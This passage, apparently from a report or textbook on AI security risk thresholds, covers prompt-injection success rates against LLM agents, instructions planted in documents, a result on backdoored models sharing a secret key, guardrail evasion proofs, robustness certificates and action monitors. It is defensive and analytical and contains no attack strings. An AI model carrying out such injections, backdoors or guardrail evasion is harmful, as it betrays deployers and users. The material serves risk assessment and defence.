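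The company must also decide whether n counts attempts or attackers. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) quotes results that Anthropic published in November 2025 for its model Claude Opus 4.5. In coding tasks, prompt injection succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with a hundred. (If attempts were independent, the repeated-attempts formula would give 99 per cent for a hundred.) At those rates, five attackers making 100 attempts each would produce an expected 500 × 0.047 = 23.5 successes, but only about three of the five would succeed at least once. The company should count attackers if a fraudster gains nothing from stealing the same invoices twice, and attempts if each success yields new invoices.

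### The evidence a limit requires

A limit is useful only if the company can show that its assistant meets it. In the simplest test, the company makes N independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate were exactly 0.5 per cent, the chance of that would be 0.995^N. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher, the company needs this chance to be 5 per cent or less:

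N ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.995) = 597.6

So it needs 598 tests without a single success. A limit ten times stricter needs about ten times as many.

| Limit on success rate | Chance of at least one success in 500 attempts | Tests needed, with no successes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Over 99.9% | 59 |
| 0.5% | 92% | 598 |
| 0.05% | 22% | 5,990 |
| 0.002% | 1% | About 149,000 |

The last row applies when a single successful attack would be catastrophic. For example, the assistant might have access to a contract archive whose publication would close the company, and the directors might accept at most a 1 per cent chance of that in any year. With 500 attempts a year, p can be no higher than 1 − 0.99^(1/500), or about 0.002 per cent. Supporting that figure would take 149,000 tests, equivalent to nearly 300 years of real attempts. Software could run that many, but skilled human testers could not, and people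 have broken systems that withstood automated attacks. Removing the assistant's access to the archive would be much cheaper than proving that nobody can get at it.

By the same arithmetic, the control that cut h to £2,000 also reduces the testing needed. It made a rate of 5 per cent tolerable, and the company can support a claim of 5 per cent with 59 tests instead of 598.

A system usually has to be much better than its limit to pass. If attacks on the assistant succeeded 0.1 per cent of the time, a fifth of what the company allows, there would still be about a 45 per cent chance of at least one success in 598 tests. The company could plan for one success and run about 950 tests instead. It must decide this before testing, because a tester who keeps adding tests until the result looks acceptable no longer has 95 per cent confidence in it. Users of statistical certification methods such as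 PROSAC also have to set a limit and a confidence level in advance.

These figures assume that the tests are independent and resemble what attackers will do. If the 598 messages are 20 templates with different names filled in, and every version of a template gives the same result, the company has effectively run only 20 tests. If no attack succeeds in 20 tests, the company can rule out only success rates above about 14 per cent.

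Resemblance is harder to establish. In Anthropic's test, a single attempt on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded more than nine times as often as the company's limit allows. In the competition on indirect prompt injection, attempts on the same model succeeded 0.5 per cent of the time, exactly the limit. The two tests used different tasks, attackers and settings. A buyer could pass or fail the same model depending on which result they quoted.

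An average success rate also hides the input an attacker would choose. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) describes 3,000 attempts to plant instructions in documents that language models used for industrial tasks, such as procurement and customs classification. Overall, 65.1 per cent succeeded. For predictive maintenance, where a model helps judge when equipment needs attention, the average was 64.0 per cent, but attacks that aimed to falsify the output succeeded 97 per cent of the time.

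The gap can be proportionally larger in a system that looks safe. Suppose the email company tests ten kinds of message in equal numbers. Nine never work and the tenth works 5 per cent of the time. The average is 0.5 per cent, so the assistant passes, but a fraudster who discovers the tenth kind can cause ten times the tolerated loss. The company should apply the limit to each kind of message separately. That takes 598 tests for each kind, or 5,980 in all, and doesn't measure the risk from any kind the testers didn't think of.

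### Limits on the chance of a severe event

Expected loss is one of four common bases for a threshold.

| Basis | Example for the email assistant | What is hardest to know |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | An average loss of no more than £50,000 a year | The number of attempts |
| Chance of a severe event | No more than a 1 per cent chance a year of losing the contract archive | Whether a very small success rate is really that small |
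| Comparison | No greater loss than when employees handled the mail alone | How much the employees' mistakes cost |
| Class of attacker | Withstands a fraudster who can only send mail | What such a fraudster will be able to do next year |

Expected loss is a suitable measure for frequent, affordable losses. It is not relevant to a loss that would close the organisation, because the organisation would not survive to average that loss against better years. Risk managers call the amount an organisation can lose without endangering its stability or long-term goals its risk-bearing capacity. Any event that would cause a loss above this amount needs its own limit on probability.

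A rating scale can hide this difference. Under the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) for public bodies, teams score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. The lowest likelihood band covers everything below 5 per cent, and the highest impact band covers every financial loss above £1 million. A 4 per cent chance of losing £10 million scores 1 × 5 = 5, and so does a one-in-a-million chance of the same loss. A near-certain loss of £20,000 scores 5 × 2 = 10, although its expected cost is about £20,000, compared with £400,000 for the 4 per cent risk. Teams may add weights for their own priorities, but weights can't distinguish between risks that fall in the same bands.

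Severe events also look different to a supplier than to its customers. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same assistant, and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of a £2 million loss. If the losses are independent, about ten companies suffer one each year, for a total of £20 million, which an insurer can plan for. But if one message works on every copy of the assistant, there may be no losses for 99 years and then £2 billion in one year. The expected loss is the same in both cases, and every customer is within its own limit. Copies of one model share weaknesses, and many proven attacks work even on models from different developers. Only the supplier, an insurer or a regulator can see and limit the combined risk.

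### Targets in aviation and industry

Other industries have set limits on the likelihood of severe events for decades. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) collect several examples in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

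Nobody could demonstrate the aviation figure by testing alone, because that would take about three billion flight-hours without such a failure. Engineers can instead combine the failure rates of parts. If an aircraft loses control only when three independent systems fail in the same hour, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of failing per hour, the chance of losing control is one in a billion per hour.

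This calculation works only for failures that don't adapt, such as metal fatigue. Attackers can pick the weakest system and reuse an attack that has worked. Suppose the email company puts three filters in front of its assistant, and each misses one fraudulent message in 1,000. The company can't claim a combined miss rate of one in a billion, because an attacker can search for a message that gets past all three. Such a message may be fairly easy to find if the filters were trained on similar data. Copying a number from aviation into AI security would suggest a precision that no test supports.

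The way these industries arrange their limits is more useful. British nuclear regulation has an upper and a lower limit. Between them, the operator must keep the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The email company might switch the assistant off if the expected loss exceeds £100,000 a year and accept anything below £10,000. At £50,000, it would have to adopt a control that costs £5,000 and prevents £30,000 of losses, but not one that costs £300,000 and prevents £3,000. A company with only one threshold has no reason to improve once it has met it, even when an effective control becomes cheap. ALARP requires the company to keep improving between the two limits, though critics call it vague and say it can stifle innovation.

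Regulators also have to decide what a limit covers. The US launch industry used to have separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. It later replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is about the same overall. If the email company allows £50,000 a year each for fraudulent messages, stolen passwords and tampered software, it has tolerated £150,000 a year in total. To keep the total at £50,000, it has to divide that amount among the three. If £30,000 goes to fraudulent messages, their highest tolerable success rate falls from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent.

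### Comparison with what the system replaces

A company that can't say how much risk is acceptable may know how much it accepted last year, and could use that as its limit. European transport regulators use a similar rule, known by its French initials, GAMAB, which allows a new system no more risk than the existing state of the art. The company would compare the email assistant with employees who read the same mail and sometimes fall for the same frauds.

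The comparison has to cover losses as well as error rates. Klemenc and Trittenbach assume that a mistake does the same damage whether a model or a person makes it. This simplifies the choice between two models, but the assumption often fails when a model replaces a person. Suppose employees act on 1 per cent of fraudulent messages, and each mistake exposes one invoice and costs £2,000. The assistant acts on only 0.5 per cent, but it can search the whole finance folder, so each mistake costs £20,000. Over 500 messages, the expected loss is £10,000 with the employees and £50,000 with the assistant, even though the assistant makes half as many mistakes.

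Employees' mistakes are also less correlated than the assistant's, because a message that fools one copy of the assistant may fool every copy. Comparing average losses would miss this difference, so the company should also compare losses in the worst plausible year.

Makers of the most advanced models increasingly use a looser comparison called marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds relative to a baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found no agreement on the baseline. Developers variously compare a model with human performance, their own previous model, an earlier state of the world or competitors' models. If the baseline moves with every release, the total risk can grow unnoticed. For example, if each new assistant is 10 per cent riskier than the one before, the seventh replacement will be nearly twice as risky as the original. Fixing the baseline to a date prevents this. The email company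 could measure its losses over the year before it installed the assistant and compare the losses under every later version with that figure.

A comparison can also preserve a bad standard. If the employees were losing £200,000 a year to fraud, an assistant that lost £190,000 would pass. Comparison is most useful as a second test, alongside an absolute limit.

### The class of attacker to be withstood

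Security engineers often find it easier to name the attackers they worry about than to estimate how many will attack. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the US research organisation RAND, works out the first approach in detail for the theft of a model's parameters. It defines five levels of security by the attack operations that a system at each level can probably defeat.

| Level | Operations the system can probably defeat | Typical attackers |
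|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers, and experienced ones who attack at random |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic professional attacks | Professional hackers making a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Attacks by crime syndicates or insiders | Leading criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
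| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The strongest states, on the few targets that matter most to them |

RAND's team interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. It listed 38 ways to steal a model, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and armed break-ins, and experts rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each was for each class of attacker. If experts rated an attack above 1 for a class, the team generally put the measures against it into the corresponding security level. The higher levels also require independent layers of defence, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

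An organisation can use such a level without knowing n, and directors can understand what they are agreeing to. A level is also harder to game by averaging, because a system has to resist every route that class of attacker could take. RAND stresses that extra protection against malicious code doesn't make up for a gap in physical security. The email company would have to apply the same rule to its stolen password and its fraudulent messages.

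However, RAND's definitions rely on "likely" and "most", and each rating refers to a single operation, so the chance that at least one of many operations succeeds is higher than the rating suggests. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top two levels. Some thought that the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND also says that the levels don't determine what security outcome a given model needs. A company still has to judge the risk and decide, for example, whether its model is worth protecting from intelligence agencies or only from crime syndicates.

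The attackers in each class also change. RAND warns that the feasibility of some attacks could shift substantially, and IFP expects AI to strengthen the weaker classes. The cost of developing an attack can mislead analysts about who would use it. A way into a popular browser might cost an estimated $500,000 to develop, which suggests that only a rich attacker would use it, but a state that already has one can use it again for very little. It is therefore safer to define a class by what its members can do than by who they are, and to update the description when new tools appear.

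In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) set out a first standard in May 2026. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) followed in August with a design for facilities that would run models at that level, using hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. Neither shows that a working data centre has resisted a top-priority attack by a state. RAND has also extended the five levels to algorithmic insights, the know-how behind AI progress, which is harder to contain because it is spread across documents, conversations and people's memories.

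These levels don't cover the email assistant's main problem, prompt injection, except where it leads to running code, because it is unlikely to help a thief steal a model. But the company can borrow the idea and require its assistant to withstand a fraudster who can send 50 messages and has no inside knowledge. The requirement also needs a maximum success rate. If ten testers play the fraudster and all fail, the company can say with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 26 per cent of such fraudsters would succeed.

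### Who may accept the risk

The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* makes senior leaders responsible for setting risk appetite and tolerance, ideally with approval from the department's board. This is sensible because an engineer who has to meet a limit will be tempted to set a convenient one. But board approval is of little use if the approved limit is unclear. The toolkit's example scale for security, which mentions prompt injection, runs from "averse" to "eager". A "cautious" department accepts limited security risks, and an "open" one gives them "cautious acceptance". An engineer can't tell from either description whether an attack success rate of 0.5 or 5 per cent is allowed. The toolkit warns that users will have problems without clearly defined and measurable levels, and it tells departments to replace its examples with their own.

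Even a precise limit may omit losses to people outside the company. The email company based its limit on its own loss of £20,000 per leak. If each leak also costs its customers £30,000, the total loss per leak is £50,000, and the company would have to reduce the attack success rate from 0.5 to 0.2 per cent to keep total annual losses within the same £50,000 limit. At the higher rate, the company keeps all the savings from the assistant, while its customers bear an expected loss of £75,000 a year that they never agreed to.

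Transferring a risk can have the same effect. The toolkit's examples include telling end users that they rely on the system's outputs at their own risk. An employee who can compare a summary with the original email can reasonably take on the duty of checking it, but a supplier whose bank details leak has no way to check anything and has probably never heard of the assistant.

Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds for the most advanced AI systems, since those systems could harm the public. Setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to see a result and then decide it is acceptable, but it also gives the company a reason to underestimate the risk. Regulators can reduce this problem by checking estimates themselves, or by requiring outside assessors who each estimate only one step of an attack, so that none can easily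 steer the total towards the limit.

Koessler and colleagues advise companies not to decide whether to release a model on estimated risk alone. They recommend using risk thresholds to help set limits on a model's capabilities, then relying mainly on those limits for the decision, because testers can measure capabilities more reliably than risk. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a capability shows that harm is possible but not how likely it is, and that measuring capabilities helps little with risks such as discrimination, which don't depend on how capable the model is. An ordinary deployer is in a better position than a frontier developer to estimate risk, because it knows what its system is for and can estimate what most failures would cost.

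Affected people can be consulted on the threshold without setting it themselves. Regulators in other industries have consulted the public on thresholds. US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter ones near schools, hospitals and prisons, where people are especially vulnerable. For AI, some researchers propose panels of developers, users and other affected groups. Consultation won't settle how to weigh money against a small chance of serious harm, but the people consulted can identify losses that the company left out of h.

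The email company's directors can reasonably accept losses that the company would bear and could survive. For losses that its customers would bear, the company needs their informed agreement or a legal rule that permits the risk and provides compensation. No single customer or supplier has the standing to accept a risk of simultaneous failure across thousands of organisations, so a public authority should set the limit for that risk. Some laws and company frameworks already contain numerical limits, though few of these limits concern attacks on ordinary deployed systems.

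### When a threshold expires

A threshold depends on estimates of n and h, and it should expire when either estimate is no longer accurate. If the company's mail filter counts 500 fraudulent messages by the end of June, the company is on course for 1,000 that year and should lower its limit to 0.25 per cent. If the company lets the assistant pay bills, h will rise, and the old limit will no longer apply even if the model hasn't changed.

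Evidence that a system meets the tolerance limit can become outdated even if the limit stays the same. Klemenc and Trittenbach note that a direct estimate of the probability of damage is specific to one model and one set of attacks, so an operator has to repeat it whenever either changes. If a supplier updates a hosted model every few weeks and the company needs 598 new tests each time, the company has to automate most of them, arrange for advance notice of updates, or stay on an older version it has already tested.

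The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* suggests reassessing risks when the underlying model changes and after each trial release, and warns that controls may become less effective over time. Setting a calendar date for reassessment is also useful, because the company will not be notified of some changes, such as a new attack tool that makes fraudulent messages ten times cheaper to write.

The company should also agree beforehand on what happens if the assistant exceeds its limit. Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a threshold could trigger further tests, or oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, who might have the power to veto the decision to proceed. The hardest case is a popular assistant that fails by a small margin, with a measured rate of, say, 0.7 per cent. The directors may raise the limit if they have learned something new about n, h or the benefits, which they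 should record, but the failure alone is not grounds for raising it.

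## What can be proved about resistance to attack

Only a proof can rule out a better attack than those the testers tried, and a proof needs an exact description of the attacks it covers. Researchers have such descriptions for some attacks on image classifiers and can prove useful results about them. For language models that accept any text, the best-known proofs show that certain guarantees are impossible.

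### A certificate for a simple classifier

A robustness certificate is a mathematical or statistical guarantee about a model's behaviour under a defined class of attacks. The usual kind guarantees that changing an image by less than a stated amount cannot alter the model's answer. Researchers often measure this amount by squaring the change to each pixel, adding up the squares and taking the square root.

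The earlier classifier multiplies each of 50,000 pixel values by plus or minus 0.01 and adds up the results. A change of length r can move its score by at most r × √(50,000 × 0.01²), or about 2.24r. If an image scores 2 above the dividing line, no change shorter than 2 / 2.24 = 0.89 can alter its label. The attack that shifts every pixel by 0.004 just reaches the line. Its length is √50,000 × 0.004, which is also 0.89, so it is as short as an attack on this image can be.

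Deep networks have no such simple formula. Exact methods search for any change within a given size that alters the label, but in 2019 they could not handle networks with more than about 100,000 internal values. Conservative methods, such as tracking the range of values each layer could produce, handle larger networks but sometimes fail to certify a safe image. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a new classifier around the network and certifies that classifier, without analysing the network itself.

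### Randomized smoothing

The new classifier labels an image in three steps:

1. It makes many copies of the image and adds random noise to every pixel of each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. The original network labels each noisy copy.
3. The classifier returns the most common label, or abstains if the vote is too close.

Suppose the network gives the winning label to a random noisy copy with probability at least p_A, and any other label with probability at most p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that the new classifier then gives the same answer for every change shorter than:

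R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28.

The formula works because an attacker who changes the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the vote can't change much. Cohen and colleagues worked out that the winning label loses the most votes when the network divides the images with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Even then, a change of length d leaves the label with a share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), where Φ turns a position back into a probability. The winning label cannot change while that share exceeds one half.

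Suppose σ is 0.5 and the network labels 90,300 of 100,000 noisy copies of an image "stop sign". Then p_A is at least 0.90, with 99.9 per cent confidence. The procedure assumes the worst case, in which the remaining 10 per cent all goes to one rival label, so p_B is 0.10. The certified radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. A change of length 0.3 leaves "stop sign" with at least 75 per cent of the votes, and its share could fall to half only if the change reached 0.64.

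The guarantee is statistical, because nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network. Cohen and colleagues accepted a 0.1 per cent chance of certifying too large a radius. The number of copies limits the radius. Even if every copy received the same label, 1,000 copies would certify a radius of only about 2.5σ, and 100,000 copies about 3.8σ. Raising σ allows larger radii, but noisier images are harder to label.

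The 2019 results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, show this trade-off. For each radius, the table uses the σ that worked best.

| Radius | Correct without an attack | Correct and certified at that radius | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

A change of length 1.0 could turn one pixel from black to white, or shift 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness steps each, out of 255. Certifying one image took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time, while labelling it using 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds.

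The certified percentages are lower limits on robust accuracy, apart from a small statistical uncertainty, whereas testing with known attacks gives only an upper limit. A certificate holds against every attack within the radius, including those nobody has invented yet. However, an attacker could still make the vote so close that the classifier keeps abstaining, which could matter in a car that relies on its output.

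### PROSAC

A buyer may care less about individual images than about how often attacks succeed. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *PROSAC*, offer a test for this. They define adversarial risk as the probability that a model labels a random image correctly and then gets it wrong after a particular attack. The risk depends on the attack's settings, such as the number of steps it takes, so they use R*, the risk under the worst settings on a finite list. They call a model (α, ζ)-safe if:

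P(the test declares R* to be at most α, when R* is really above α) ≤ ζ

Feng and colleagues set α at 0.10 and ζ at 0.05, so a model whose true risk is above 10 per cent has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. Loosely speaking, this gives 95 per cent confidence, or 1 − ζ, although one summary line in the paper mistakenly gives the confidence as ζ. It doesn't mean that a model that passes has a 95 per cent chance of being safe. If a buyer tested 100 unsafe models, up to five would pass on average, even though none of them was safe.

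The test runs the attack on n images and counts the successes, k, for each setting. It then calculates a p-value, which limits how likely such a low count would be if the true risk were above α:

p = min{ exp(−n × h(k/n, α)), e × P(Bin(n, α) ≤ k) }

Here h(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)), and Bin(n, α) is the number of successes in n independent attempts that each succeed with probability α. The model passes if the largest p-value across all the settings is at most ζ. With 1,000 images, the model passes only if the attack succeeds on at most 80 of them under every setting. The p-value is about 0.048 for 80 successes and 0.063 for 81. If no attack succeeds, the formula reduces to (1 − α)ⁿ, the same formula used to calculate that the email company needed 598 tests.

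Trying every setting takes a long time, so Feng and colleagues use a search that chooses each new setting based on earlier results. They compensate for the search's errors by requiring the p-value to fall below a limit stricter than ζ. However, the paper gives the size of this correction only up to unstated constants, so an auditor could not calculate the stricter limit from it.

They tested nine image models of two designs, ResNets and vision transformers, on 1,000 ImageNet images. They used two white-box and two black-box attacks, and ran one of the white-box attacks under two measures of how much an image was changed. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same design, and vision transformers did better than ResNets. Models trained on adversarial examples were generally safer but noticeably less accurate on ordinary images. All the models became less safe as the attacks were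 allowed to change the images more.

PROSAC's guarantee covers one specified attack, with a fixed limit on how much the image can change and a fixed way of measuring that change. A model that passes can still fail against a new attack, whereas smoothing's guarantee covers any attack within its certified radius. The images used in the PROSAC test must also be a random sample of those the model will receive, but an attacker can choose the easiest targets. Because the definition of adversarial risk counts only images the model first labels correctly, a model that gets everything wrong has a risk of zero, so a PROSAC result means little without the model's ordinary accuracy.

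### Whether certificates make a system secure

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, argue that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". Their main point is that a certificate guarantees a constant answer, which may be wrong. A classifier that labels everything "stop sign" would qualify for a certificate on every image. An image that an attacker has already altered can also be certified, because the wrong label may be as stable as the right one. Researchers can discard such cases in a laboratory because they know the true label, which isn't available in deployment.

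Certificates also cover only the kind of change they measure. If the 0.64 certificate applies to an image of 50,000 pixels and an attacker shifts every pixel by the same amount, it covers shifts only up to 0.64 / √50,000 = 0.0029, less than one brightness step. Slightly rotating a picture changes many pixels a lot, so the result usually falls outside the radius even though a person would barely notice the difference. These certificates do not cover backdoors or model theft. Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to search, so they advise owners to restrict access to the certificates.

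Cullen and colleagues accept that the answer cannot change anywhere within the certified radius, and the best reply starts from this fact. Suppose a system receives an image with a certificate of 0.64, and nobody knows whether an attacker has altered it. If someone did alter it by less than 0.64, the original image lies within the radius, so the model must give it the same label. No attack of that size can have changed the answer, although the certificate doesn't show whether one took place. If the model would have labelled the original image correctly, its answer for the altered image is also correct.

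Cullen and colleagues accept the objection that partial protection is still protection, but they expect the word "guarantee" to make owners complacent. They support this prediction mainly by comparison with privacy guarantees that companies have used as advertising. The risk of complacency is a good reason to state the measure, the radius and the uncovered attacks on every certificate, but not to do without a certificate where the attacker really is limited to small changes.

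The fraudster in the email company example isn't limited to small changes. A message telling the assistant to send out an invoice need not resemble any legitimate message, so a guarantee about small changes doesn't help against it.

### Vassilev's proof

Many systems that accept any text rely on guardrails, which check a model's inputs, outputs or actions against a policy. Vassilev (2026), the first author on NIST's attack taxonomy, has published what he presents as a proof that guardrails must fail. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of rules strong enough for basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. It uses a 1974 version by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the length of computer programs.

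The proof uses a checker C(T, p), a program that returns 1 if and only if statement T is true and p is a valid proof of it. A policy Π divides all possible prompts into those it allows and a set Γ that it "deems unacceptable and blocks". Vassilev argues that Γ is infinite, because adding harmless text to a blocked prompt gives a longer prompt that also belongs in Γ. For a prompt x in Γ and a number n, T is the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits".

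1. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since Γ is infinite, T is true of infinitely many prompts in it.
2. Now write a program that works through the prompts in Γ and all possible proofs, in order of length. It stops when the checker accepts a proof of T for some prompt, and outputs that prompt.
3. The program has to contain the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits. The rest has a fixed length. If the fixed part takes 10,000 bits and n is a million, the whole program takes about 10,020 bits.
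4. If the program ever stopped, it would output a prompt that provably no program of a million bits or fewer can output. But a program of 10,020 bits would just have done so. It therefore never stops, and the checker never accepts a proof of T for any prompt in Γ.

This is a sound use of Chaitin's argument, provided a program can list the prompts in Γ. It shows that some true statements about blocked prompts have no proof. Vassilev then concludes that no policy will stop every adversarial prompt. NIST's June 2026 news release, *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems*, likewise says that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust" and that some prompt will always get an AI system to disregard its rules.

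That conclusion does not follow, because the unprovable statement is about how long a program must be to output x, not about whether x is harmful or whether the guardrail lets it through. A guardrail can block a prompt without finding the shortest program that outputs it. Vassilev first illustrates T with the statement that x is unacceptable to the policy, but the proof uses the statement about program length.

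The proof can't establish that every guardrail can be evaded, because it also applies to a guardrail that blocks every prompt. Γ then contains all possible prompts, and every step of the proof still works. There are infinitely many prompts that no short program can output, and no checker can prove this of any of them once n is large enough, but the guardrail still blocks them all.

Nobody would deploy that guardrail, but the proof doesn't assume that it is useful, and the same problem arises with a guardrail that has some use. A bank's chatbot could accept ten fixed questions about opening hours and block everything else. The theorem applies because the chatbot blocks infinitely many prompts, but an attacker can't jailbreak it with any of the ten harmless questions it accepts. Vassilev's definition also causes a difficulty, because if Γ contains only prompts that the policy blocks, no member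 of Γ can be an example of evasion. A proof of evasion would have to define harmful prompts separately and show that the guardrail allows one of them.

Vassilev also offers a version for real systems, which can read only a limited amount of text. This makes Γ finite and weakens the argument. A program can always print a prompt by containing its full text, so T is false for every prompt in Γ when n is large enough. Vassilev counts this case as satisfying the theorem because the checker never accepts a proof of T. But the theorem is that some true statement cannot be proved, and here T is false.

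Besides the proof, Vassilev argues informally that a finite set of rules can't keep up with the limitless ways of disguising a request. This is plausible for filters that look for particular wording, but not for every set of rules, since a single rule such as "block anything longer than 100 characters" can cover infinitely many prompts. Adaptive tests such as those by Nasr and colleagues are better evidence that a determined attacker can usually get past today's guardrails. Vassilev's practical advice to keep attacking, updating and preparing to recover makes sense on that evidence alone.

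### Impossibility results that hold

Two papers from November 2026 avoid the problem by requiring a guardrail to block everything forbidden and allow everything permitted, so a guardrail that blocks everything fails.

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, consider agents that write and run programs. They take one dangerous program and count as dangerous every other program that gives the same results for the same inputs. They prove that no algorithmic guardrail can block all of these programs without also blocking others. This follows from Rice's theorem, a classic result that no algorithm can always tell from a program's text whether the program has a given kind of behaviour.

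Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, give a more general condition. If a model can produce every possible string of text, an error-free guardrail exists if and only if the policy is decidable, which means that some algorithm always correctly determines whether an output is forbidden. An error-free guardrail would itself be such an algorithm, so it can exist only if the policy is decidable. If the policy is undecidable, every guardrail misjudges infinitely many outputs, because a finite number of errors could be fixed with a list of corrections, which would produce an error-free guardrail.

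An algorithm can check whether text contains a banned phrase, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it would delete customer records. For any calculation, one can write a program that runs it and then deletes the records. The program reaches the deletion only if the calculation finishes. A perfect guardrail would therefore have to determine whether any given calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do that.

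Real systems have limits on text length, memory and running time, so neither result applies to them directly. With a maximum length, the number of forbidden outputs is finite, and a complete list of them would be a perfect guardrail. But Amer and colleagues show that, for an undecidable policy, no general method produces the right list for every length. Franco and Gershenson show that limits on an agent's memory and tools can make its safety decidable, provided that an algorithm can recognise the dangerous programs. Even then, the time needed can be enormous. If a tester can only observe how an agent responds, and the agent's memory holds ten digits, the tester must in the worst case check 10¹⁰ + 9 situations before declaring the agent safe.

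These are worst cases, and a particular agent may be easy to check. The title of Franco and Gershenson's paper is therefore too broad. They prove only that no single method can certify every safe agent without also certifying some unsafe ones. Engineers can still prove that a particular system has a particular property, as they have for the core of an operating system.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) uses cryptography to prove another kind of limit, on filters that may reword or reject a prompt before a model sees it. If a sufficiently robust way of hiding a mark in text exists, someone can alter a model so that it shares a secret key with a source of harmful prompts, and no efficient filter stops those prompts from working. The altered model behaves like the original on ordinary prompts. This result is more relevant to a dishonest supplier than to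 a fraudster who can only send mail, because the fraudster shares no key with the company's model.

### What the proofs mean for a threshold

None of these results gives an attack success rate. A guardrail that misjudges infinitely many possible outputs may still be wrong about only one in a billion of the outputs it checks, because most of those it would misjudge may never occur. Amer and colleagues prove that for any policy and any fixed pattern of use, some guardrail blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks permitted outputs less often than any chosen rate above zero. It allows a long enough list of common permitted outputs and blocks everything else. The proof doesn't give a general way to build such a guardrail.

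A low average error isn't enough when an attacker can choose the inputs. According to Amer and colleagues, the expected loss per use is at least the share of uses that come from attackers, times the chance that an attacker gets a forbidden output past the guardrail, times the smallest loss when that happens. No theorem supplies any of these three numbers. Their product is much like the email company's n × p × h, but counted per use instead of per year.

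Franco and Gershenson suggest measuring safety by the attacker's effort, which is close to the idea of work factor in security engineering. An agent would count as safe at level k if every dangerous input takes more than k units of effort to produce. Doubling the attacker's computing time adds one unit, and so does making the attacker's program one bit longer. They doubt the measure would be practical, because the number of inputs to check grows exponentially with k.

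Amer and colleagues recommend that policies about meaning or effects replace "the system must never output this" with a tolerated error rate, under a stated pattern of use and a stated attacker. An absolute ban can still make sense for a specified action, such as sending a file from the finance folder to an outside address, because a monitor that sees every action before it happens and can stop it can enforce the ban without error. A rule against misleading employees about an invoice concerns meaning, so it needs a maximum error rate instead, supported by tests.

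## Reducing risk outside the model

A mail server that blocks finance files from going to outside addresses will block them even when a fraudster has completely fooled the model. In the 2025 revision of a paper first circulated in 2023, Raff and colleagues argue that most companies don't need models trained to resist attack, because attacks are unlikely or because a control outside the model, such as this one, works better.

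### When a robust model is worth its cost

The argument starts by comparing the cost of errors. Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy A, a share q of its inputs are attacks, and a robust version would be less accurate by z. An ordinary error costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as it gets other inputs wrong. The average cost per input is then:

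Ordinary model: cₙ(1 − q)(1 − A) + cₐq

Robust model: (cₙ(1 − q) + cₐq)(1 − A + z)

The two costs are equal when:

z = cₐqA / (cₙ(1 − q) + cₐq)

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this reduces to z = qA. For a model that is 95 per cent accurate and receives one attack in every 100 inputs, z is 0.95 percentage points, so a robust version has to be at least 94.05 per cent accurate to be worth having. This threshold doesn't account for the computing needed for training, which can be 100 to over 1,000 times as much for a robust model.

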